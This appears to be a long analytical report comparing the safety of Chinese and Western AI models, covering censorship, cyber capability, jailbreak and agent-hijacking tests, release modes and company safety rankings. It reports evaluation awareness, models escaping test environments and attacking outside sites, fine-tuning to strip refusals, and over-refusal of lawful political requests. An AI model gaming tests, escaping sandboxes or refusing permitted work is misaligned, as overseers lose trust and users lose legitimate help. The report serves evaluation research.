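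Some Chinese models give false or incomplete answers to political questions, which is a serious objection to treating censorship as just another kind of refusal. A model that won't explain how to make nerve gas doesn't usually give false information about what nerve gas is. But one Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Another answer, about internet censorship in China, left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. Some of these errors may be ordinary mistakes rather than censorship, and two of the Chinese models did no worse than the non-Chinese ones.

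Alibaba seems to be moving from refusals to slanted answers. In Frank's tests, a Qwen model from September 2024 refused 6% of sensitive prompts in Chinese, one from April 2025 refused 25%, and two from February 2026 refused none. Over the same period, the average slant rose from 4.3 to 5.0 on a five-point scale. The test used only 16 prompts, and the automated judge that scored the slant tends to flag political evasion far more often than people do, so the direction is more believable than the exact scores. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a similar shift in models that also process images.

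China's rules give developers a reason to make this change, since a chatbot that refuses too many ordinary questions about the political system can fail the pre-launch test. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, Chinese models deflected 23% of political requests, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. A survey that counted only refusals would miss these answers.

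The claim about training methods still holds for slanted answers, because the grader in the earlier GRPO example could reward a misleading answer as easily as a refusal. But a user may never find out that a fluent answer is false, whereas a user who gets a refusal knows that the model has withheld something and can look elsewhere.

### Who decides what is harmful

A chemist can test whether a recipe for nerve gas works, but no comparable test can show whether an answer harms the national image. Officials decide that, and they can change their minds. The China Media Project describes sample test questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as a possible form of terrorism. A body that helped draft the Chinese standard also worked on the questions.

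When the boundary is unclear and companies are penalised for allowing too much, it is safer for them to refuse too much. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. The Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. When the team asked the models to classify such requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95% of them as non-mobilising, so those three weren't refusing because they couldn't tell the difference. The fourth refused to classify some of the items. Liu and colleagues can't say whether legal caution, general safety training or the training data produced the extra refusals.

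Chinese researchers also have ideas of safety that don't come from the state. Colville found a question in a test set from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that asks how to answer a mother who says boys can't wear skirts. DeepSeek's model readily supported the boy.

Western models also refuse some political requests. Besides the 23% refusal rate in the table above, Osmonbekov describes a test of ten commercial models, nearly all American, run by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but produced all five about Donald Trump. One refusal from Meta's Llama 4 included the explanation that such criticism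 could be "sensitive or illegal" in China, although the researchers were in Australia.

*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, only two of them from Chinese developers, and found some political censorship in most. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* found signs of Chinese censorship in every model it examined.

Frank's results seem to contradict this. He compared questions about sensitive events in China with questions about parallel Western ones, such as the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University, and found that the leading Western models treated the two almost identically. Frank probably got different results because he asked models to discuss events such as Tiananmen, while the Oversight Board and Liu's team asked for help with political action. Western models apparently sometimes hesitate to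 give that help, for example with writing a flyer.

The technical similarity doesn't settle whether the two systems are morally equivalent. Refusing to help with a weapon protects other people from the user. It is hard to defend refusing to help with a lawful petition as safety, whichever company does it, because that protects the government from its citizens. The two systems still differ in who decides what a chatbot refuses. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests, so a user who dislikes Claude's caution can switch to one of them. A developer in China that made the same choice for a public chatbot would risk losing its permission to operate.

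### Whether skill at one target transfers

Staff who have learned to test and retrain a model to follow the content rules could use the same skills to stop it from helping with weapons. They would need specialists to judge the answers, since someone who can recognise a separatist slogan may not recognise a step in making a pathogen.

The training itself probably transfers less than the staff's experience. When Naseh and colleagues trained a model to censor questions about Taiwan, it also began to censor other subjects that are sensitive in China, so refusal can spread to related topics. But if most models represent political and dangerous content separately, as Frank's results suggest, training a model to refuse questions about Taiwan seems unlikely to make it much better at refusing questions about nerve gas.

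Political training also requires less reliability than safety training. Colville asked DeepSeek's updated R1 five times to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Three times it gave a stock answer, and twice it answered fully and recommended the World Uyghur Congress, a critic of the Chinese government. Liu and colleagues found that rewording got the Chinese models to comply with 74.5% of the political requests they had first refused in English. Across all the models, how often a model refused was almost unrelated to how well it resisted rewording. Only Claude and Gemini did well on both.

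A censor can tolerate that failure rate because most people stop after the first refusal. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "friction" for this kind of control, which works by making information tiresome to get. Friction does little to stop someone who keeps trying to get help with a weapon. CAICT's own tests suggest that the weakness extends beyond politics, since one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced 200% more harmful content under attack. So a developer could meet the content rules very well and still have safeguards that a patient attacker can get around.

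## How do Chinese and Western models compare under the same safety tests?

Most comparisons of Chinese and Western models come from outside evaluators, because Chinese developers rarely publish safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, according to the Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis gave no equivalent figure for American companies, and the Chinese companies may have run tests they did not publish.

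Evaluators run capability tests, which measure what a model can do, such as breaking into a simulated network, and safeguard tests, which measure whether it will help someone who asks for something dangerous. A model that refuses to attempt a capability test looks less capable than it is, so evaluators often ask American companies to switch off their filters for these tests. The results then don't measure how well the filters work.

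### What the models can do

Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, is the Chinese model that outsiders have examined most closely. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July and found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks on hardened software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview.

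Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a similar result with its own tests. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. This put it four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with the six to ten months UK AISI had measured for open models through most of 2025. Irregular, a private testing company, also placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 but found it less reliable (*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*). The capability finding is fairly secure because three evaluators reached it using different tests.

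A month later, the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report had GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, which gives some idea of how much a score can vary between runs. But Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious level of attack in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in 20 on average.

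The institutes also set the models a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this shows that the model can attack small, weakly protected systems once someone has given it a way in.

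The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lagged. This is plausible because closed services block many requests for exploits, so a competitor can collect few answers to them. But Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains, and the test scores can't show whether it did.

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. Axios reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Chinese models are now close enough to the frontier in cybersecurity that weak safeguards on them could lead to real harm.

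### What the models refuse

CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2 gave mixed results. The model refused most of the 30 cyber requests that clearly stated a malicious purpose, even when testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to work as an agent and build an exploit.

Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 to respond to malicious wording and paid less attention to dangerous requests with no stated motive. This could be a failure to generalise, or it could be deliberate, since security testers need exploits too. Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that Z.ai designed the later GLM-5.3's protections to separate harmful activity from bug fixing, teaching and authorised testing. If Z.ai had the same aim for GLM-5.2, the model complies with some requests because Z.ai's goal differed from Anthropic's, not because its technique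 was worse.

GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models in the comparison. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so counting the questions it answered would overstate how useful those answers were to an attacker.

GLM-5.2 did best at resisting hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads while working for someone else. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded in its final tests. When CAISI used software to search for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

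These results fit the commercial pattern in post-training. Developers have a strong reason to fix agent hijacking because it harms their paying customers. They have less commercial reason to make models refuse biology questions, since refusals protect strangers and may annoy customers who had a good reason to ask.

### Why two biology results seem to disagree

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, appears to have found GLM-5.2 much more permissive than CAISI did. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its cyber test. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked some biology questions.

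The most likely explanation is that the two organisations gave the models different kinds of request. CAISI selected questions for their sensitivity, while SaferAI used dual-use tasks, which could serve either medicine or weapons and which a model may treat as ordinary science. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 likewise refused most of the openly malicious requests but none of the exploit tasks.

The scoring may also differ. CAISI reports how many answers were "fully compliant" with the request, so a vague or partial answer doesn't count. For example, a model that answered six of ten questions in full and four in part would have refused none, but its full compliance rate would be 60%. Both findings could therefore be correct even if the questions were identical.

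Neither result shows how much GLM-5.2 would help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the biology was right.

### Safeguards on the newer models

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 covers safeguards only briefly, finding that they did not stop the model from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the same tests, so refusals can't be compared directly. UK AISI likewise wrote that safeguards barely impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks at first but complied after a small number of repeat attempts.

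Anthropic made the most direct comparison for GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude with its safeguards on. Z.ai had held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its protections, so the result is disappointing, even allowing for Anthropic being a competitor.

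Other Western models do much worse than Claude, however. The Next Web also reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comparing Z.ai with xAI might have shown a much smaller gap.

### Rankings of several developers

Tests that cover many companies help separate the effect of nationality from the quality of individual developers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) scores nine developers on four risks from the EU's code of practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Higher scores are better.

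| Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | United States | 67.5 |
| xAI | United States | 59.6 |
| Z.ai | China | 59.3 |
| Google | United States | 50.9 |
| Alibaba | China | 48.3 |
| Meta | United States | 33.9 |
| DeepSeek | China | 31.6 |
| Mistral | France | 17.9 |

The American average is about 57 and the Chinese average about 46. Adding Mistral lowers the Western average to about 51. Anthropic and Meta, both American, are almost 40 points apart, so a model's developer is a better predictor of its score than its country is.

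The dashboard's scores depend on how much weight its settings give to capability and whether they show worst-case or average results, so the scores don't measure safeguards alone. Its loss-of-control test consists of multiple-choice questions about whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems. A model can choose the right answer and still behave badly when it has tools.

A team led from Fudan University in Shanghai found similarly mixed results when it tested three American and two Chinese language models (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*). On standard safety questions, GPT-5.2 gave safe answers 91.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 88.1%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on the social bias component.

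The models no longer ranked by country when the researchers attacked them. GPT-5.2 stayed safe in 82% of cases under the worst attack. That share fell to 12% for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 and 4% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, so the two weakest models came from different countries. The gap between the two American models was larger than the gap between GPT-5.2 and Doubao.

Ma and colleagues also compared two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Google's model gave safe results 52% of the time on a standard test, against 40% for ByteDance's. Given a risky prompt, Google's model tended to alter it and produce a milder picture, while ByteDance's tended either to block the request or to let something quite harmful through. Both were poor at recognising political subversion and infringement of intellectual property, although Chinese standards require developers to test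 for both. ByteDance may filter out such images elsewhere in its products, but the Chinese requirements had evidently not made the model itself good at recognising them.

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report from Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which follows 15 leading developers worldwide. The report covers the third quarter of 2025. On safeguards, 40% of the models scored above 80 points and 20% scored below 60. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 on every test. Honesty was a widespread weakness rather than a specifically Chinese one, since only four models scored above 80 on MASK, an American honesty test, and 30% scored below 50.

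### Filters, language and the evaluators' interests

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers with no added filter. It accessed the American models through their public services and left the companies' filters on for the safeguard tests. This setup is a poor way to compare how well the two companies trained their models, but it fairly represents what an attacker faces, since anyone can run GLM-5.2 without a filter, while the public version of Claude comes with Anthropic's filters on.

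Suppose an American and a Chinese model each refuse 70 of 100 dangerous requests, and the American company's filter catches 20 of the other 30. The American service then blocks 90 requests and the downloaded Chinese model blocks 70, even though the models are equally cautious. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. Z.ai told Reuters that it had added request screening and monitoring to GLM-5.3, but these don't necessarily come with the downloaded weights.

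A comparison of training alone would require the American models' refusal rates with the filters off. CAISI had access to unfiltered versions of these models but used them only to measure capability.

Language could distort the results too. CAISI's assessment gives no separate scores for requests in Chinese, even though Z.ai has many Chinese users and a legal reason to train its models carefully in that language. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models asked about political subjects in Chinese often deflected requests without openly refusing. A grader who looked only for refusals would make such a model seem more permissive than it was. Asking every model the same weapons and cyber questions in English and Chinese would show whether language affects those results too.

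The evaluators may also have a stake in the results. Anthropic sells a product that competes with GLM-5.3 and has argued for export controls on chips. CAISI belongs to the department that administers those controls. There is also political pressure in Washington. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared their spread to that of Huawei's telecoms equipment and recommended building an American alternative.

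Evaluators' findings don't always favor their own country's models. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 strongly resisted hijacking, the Fudan-led team ranked GPT-5.2 first, and Concordia put the Claude and GPT families ahead of every Chinese one. These results are more credible because the evaluators had no national reason to want them. The choice of questions is a subtler source of bias. In December 2025, CAISI (2025) scored models on how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. A model that satisfied Chinese regulators would probably do badly on this measure.

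### Models that recognise a test

All of these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour accordingly. Researchers call the ability to make this distinction "evaluation awareness".

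Chinese models have recently developed evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research laboratory's finding that within a few months they went from almost none to nearly the level of American models. In its reasoning about one scenario, DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional.

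This affects comparisons between dates as well as between countries. If American models recognised tests in 2025 and Chinese ones did not, that year's scores may have made the American models look safer than they were. A Chinese model that looks safer in 2026 may also have become better at noticing tests. In cybersecurity, recognising a test could instead make a model look more dangerous. A model may be more likely to attack a network it recognises as simulated, because there is no real victim, so GLM-5.2's failure to refuse exploit tasks might overstate what it would do for a real criminal.

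Researchers often can't measure awareness the same way in Chinese and American models. They can usually read everything an open Chinese model writes while reasoning, but American companies often show outsiders only a summary. Neither the full text nor the summary necessarily shows why the model acted as it did.

Models from both countries have also escaped test environments. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment, though it did not try to breach other companies' websites. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents over the summer in which their models did attack outside sites. These cases support the idea that similar models fail in similar ways, but they can't be used to rank the two countries because the test set-ups differed.

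### Whether the safeguard gap has narrowed

In CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as American ones to follow an attacker's malicious instructions.

By July 2026, GLM-5.2 was refusing most openly malicious cyber requests under CAISI's best public jailbreak, and public hijacking attacks no longer worked on it. At least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, has therefore fixed in its own model much of what CAISI found wrong in a separate evaluation of another Chinese company's models. But the other Chinese models that CAISI tested alongside GLM-5.2 appeared less robust, so Z.ai may have pulled ahead of its Chinese competitors without the group as a whole catching up.

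Concordia's results are better for measuring change because the platform follows many developers over time. Concordia AI concluded in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. These trends cover Chinese and Western models together, so they don't show whether the gap between the two groups has narrowed.

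On the evidence so far, the safety gap has narrowed for simple malicious requests and for hijacking, at least at Z.ai. It remains wide for sensitive biology and, compared with Claude, for long cyber tasks. The capability gap has shrunk by several months, so a safeguard failure in a Chinese model now gives an attacker more useful help than it did in 2025.

Some Chinese developers have since reduced the danger without relying on refusals. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Tencent had cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had taken a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both releases followed a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. A test that counted only refusals would not show this improvement, because a model with weaker attack skills may still agree to every malicious request.

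## Does open or closed release matter more than nationality?

The tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 compared Chinese models that anyone can download with American models that mostly run on their developers' servers. If the Chinese models do worse, the cause could be the developer's country, the form of release or something that tends to accompany both. A few Western companies publish their models' weights and a few Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and those cases help distinguish between the explanations.

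### What a developer can do after launch

A company that hosts its model can filter requests, ban abusers, check who opens an account and look for suspicious patterns across conversations. If someone finds a new jailbreak, the company can retrain the model and give every user the new version at once. It can also launch in stages. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to organisations it trusted, so that they could repair their defences, and later built a weaker version for the public.

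Monitoring also lets a company notice misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it said was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by an American nonprofit. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified victims. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no developer could have seen the attack.

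But a company has to act on what it sees. The Future of Life Institute also describes an 18-year-old who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI staff had reportedly flagged his conversations and recommended telling the police, but the company only banned his account and did not detect the second one he opened. Filters are imperfect too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

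Once a model can be downloaded, its developer has to rely on what it did before release: the data it trained on, the refusals it taught and the version it chose to publish. A licence is a poor substitute for the controls the developer gives up. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, a use that Meta's licence forbade. Developers could in theory make refusals resistant to further training, but the Future of Life Institute found no such protection in the open models of Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral.

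The same model can be both hosted and downloadable, as DeepSeek's R1 is. Many people who use open models rely on a hosting company because, as Webster points out, the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. The hosting company may add its own controls, but the developer can't make it do so.

### Why a simple comparison fails

Nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, while American frontier models are closed, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The Chinese models also trailed the American ones by an average of seven months. Claude and DeepSeek therefore differ in country, form of release and distance from the frontier, and testing only those two models cannot separate the effects of these three differences.

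The table shows where the main models fall. The most useful cells are the top right and the bottom left.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| **Western** | Claude, GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok 4.3, Muse Spark | gpt-oss, Llama 4, Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open, Mistral Large 3 |
| **Chinese** | Qwen3.6-Max, Doubao | DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 |

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI did the most thorough safety testing known for any model in the top-right cell. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how the company tried to find out what an attacker with the weights could achieve. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that had millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

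To reduce refusals, they first ran more reinforcement learning on gpt-oss with a reward for complying with unsafe prompts, much like the reversed grader in the earlier ransomware example. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model's scores on general tests held up.

They then trained gpt-oss to be dangerous. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including questions from WMDP and LAB-Bench, the American tests that the Shanghai risk framework also uses. They had another model insert errors into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

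They compared the modified gpt-oss with OpenAI's closed o3 model, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. It was worse than human experts at debugging protocols. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, ran four more biology tests and found that it performed about as well as o3.

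OpenAI also asked how much the release would add to what people could already download. It compared gpt-oss mainly with Chinese models (DeepSeek's R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological risk, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They had not given the Chinese models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added.

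By this reasoning, each capable open model makes the next one look less dangerous by comparison, so Chinese releases can weaken the case for caution at an American company. Chinese and Western release decisions can therefore become more alike without anyone adopting a safety method.

The study also tested data filtering, a safeguard that should survive the removal of refusals. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. After the team removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. The filtering evidently wasn't strong enough to make much difference.

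### The other Western open models

Other Western companies have released open models with much less testing. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta published Llama 4's weights without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral offered a framework for moderating what users type, but did not test further for dangerous capabilities. So being Western and open does not predict how carefully a developer tests.

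Meta has since twice changed how it releases models, which allows a comparison within one company. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, its first model without open weights (The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*). This time it published a long account of how it tested the model and decided to launch it (Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*). Outside testers, including SecureBio and Irregular, examined the model before Meta's staff used it widely. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards posed high chemical and biological risk, but concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

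Closed release may not fully explain the extra work, because other things had changed too. Meta had a new laboratory, which built the model and rebuilt the training process. Muse Spark was also far more capable than Llama 4 Maverick, scoring 52 on a general index to Maverick's 18, so there was more danger to test for. California's law on safety frameworks had also taken effect in January.

Meta then resumed publishing weights. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that scored 35 on a later version of the index, compared with 57 for Meta's closed flagship at the time (Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer*, 2026). A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October (CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, says Meta based the model on Muse Spark 1.2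 and gave it extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls.

That training is sensible for ordinary users, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that a capable attacker could remove it. Meta also assumed in its original risk rating that the model would run as a chat service under its own control (*Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*). For the open version, the most useful evidence would be a test of what the model can do after hostile fine-tuning.

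Meta still keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally withholds its most advanced technology for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. If companies keep their most dangerous models closed, open and closed models will differ in capability as well as safeguards, even within one country.

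### Closed Chinese models

Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 on its own service. Webster thinks it probably did so for commercial reasons, since it runs a huge cloud business and wants customers to buy its other services. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models and sought a share of the revenue from companies that host them. If Webster is right, the closed release is little evidence of how dangerous Alibaba thought the model was.

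The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found Alibaba's test results better than expected and praised its openness about misaligned behaviour in its models. One safety team works on Qwen and another on security across the company. But the institute found no public mention of outside testing before launch, no public reward for reporting flaws, and no published safety framework. Hosting gave Alibaba control, but the company lacked the outside checks that the leading American companies also have.

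ByteDance's closed model Doubao rarely stayed safe under the worst attack in the Fudan-led study, so keeping a model closed does not guarantee that it resists attack. The institute's index does not cover ByteDance, which leaves less evidence about the company's wider practice.

### A check with HarmBench

HarmBench, part of Stanford University's HELM Safety tests, tests whether a model resists jailbreaks. The best score is 1. The Future of Life Institute retrieved results on 3 November 2025 and 31 May 2026.

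| Developer | Country | November 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5 (closed): 0.98 | GPT-5.5 (closed): 0.99 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (closed): 0.92 | Claude Opus 4.7 (closed): 0.94 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed): 0.65 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed): 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | Grok-4 (closed): 0.40 | Grok 4.3 (closed): 0.91 |
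| Meta | United States | Llama 4 Maverick (open): 0.66 | No score |
| Mistral | France | Not covered | Mistral Large 3 (open): 0.47 |
| DeepSeek | China | R1 (open): 0.47 | V4 Pro (open): 0.68 |
| Z.ai | China | No score | GLM-5.1 (open): 0.80 |
| Alibaba | China | No score | Qwen3.6-Max (closed): 0.99 |

In November, neither release type nor nationality explained the scores well. Llama 4, an open model, scored slightly higher than Gemini, a closed one, and Grok-4, a closed American model, scored lowest. The comparison was incomplete because it included no closed Chinese model.

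In the May results, scores differ more by release mode than by nationality. The five Western models average 0.84 and the three Chinese ones 0.82, while the closed models average 0.94 and the open ones 0.65. Closed models also score higher within each group. In the West, the closed models average 0.93 and Mistral's open one scores 0.47. In China, Alibaba's closed model scores 0.99 and the two open ones average 0.74.

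The three open models have the lowest HarmBench scores of the eight. If scores were unrelated to release mode, the chance of this would be 1 in 56, since there are 56 ways to choose three models from eight. That would be fairly strong evidence of a link if HarmBench were the only test available, but other tests in the same index give different results.

GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, had the best score on AIR-Bench, which has 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies. It appropriately refused 94% of requests, compared with 93% for GPT-5.5, 86% for Qwen3.6-Max and 40% for Mistral Large 3. However, GLM-5.1 scored only 0.46 on XSTest, which also checks whether a model helps with harmless requests, so it may simply refuse a lot.

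On dangerous virology questions, closed release made no consistent difference either. Lower scores are better on this test, according to the index, so a score is apparently the share of questions that a model answered. Qwen3.6-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both closed, scored 99.5%. The open DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 100% and GLM-5.1 98.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 were much more cautious, at 42.3% and 43.9%. A hosted service could filter these questions, but Google and Alibaba evidently weren't blocking many.

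HELM's overall averages are less useful than the separate scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro's predecessor scored 0.96 on a social bias test, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0, probably because of a scoring fault. Its average of 0.87 leaves that test out, while Mistral's average of 0.67 includes a suspicious 0.14 on the same test. Without that score, Mistral's average would be about 0.81.

As with CAISI's safeguard tests, a filter on the developer's service may account for part of a closed model's HarmBench score.

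### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute's index is mainly about companies and covers much more than refusals. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI), governance, and information sharing. The experts could choose how to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

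| Company | Country | Were the weights of its frontier model open? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | No | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | No | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | No | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | No | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | Yes | 0.47 |
| Mistral | France | Yes | 0.33 |

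Companies with closed frontier models average 1.63, compared with 0.56 for those with open ones. Western companies average 1.54, compared with 0.74 for Chinese ones. Both gaps depend heavily on the top three companies, which are all American and closed. Within China, release mode makes no visible difference, since Alibaba and Z.ai are nearly tied. Outside the top three, xAI's failing grade shows that neither being American nor keeping weights closed guarantees a good score.

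The index score also depends partly on release mode, because one indicator covers whether a company prevents others from training away its safeguards. The index relies on public documents and a voluntary survey, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer. A company that does good safety work without disclosing it can therefore get a poor grade.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* shows no sign of convergence in company practice. In the previous edition (2025), the three Chinese companies averaged 1.04 and the five American ones 1.87. In July 2026 the averages were 0.74 and 1.78, so the gap grew from about 0.8 to 1.0. The institute had added two indicators and changed part of its panel, so a change of this size may not mean much.

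A company's grade can fall even as its model scores better on a safety benchmark. Between the two editions, xAI's HarmBench score rose from 0.40 to 0.91, while its company score fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Reviewers objected to Grok's reported production of sexual images of real people, including minors, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

### Size, distance from the frontier and leadership

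Company size doesn't explain much of this. Alibaba is a technology giant and Z.ai a much smaller specialist, yet their scores on the index are almost the same. Money probably matters more for work such as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which few small companies could afford to repeat.

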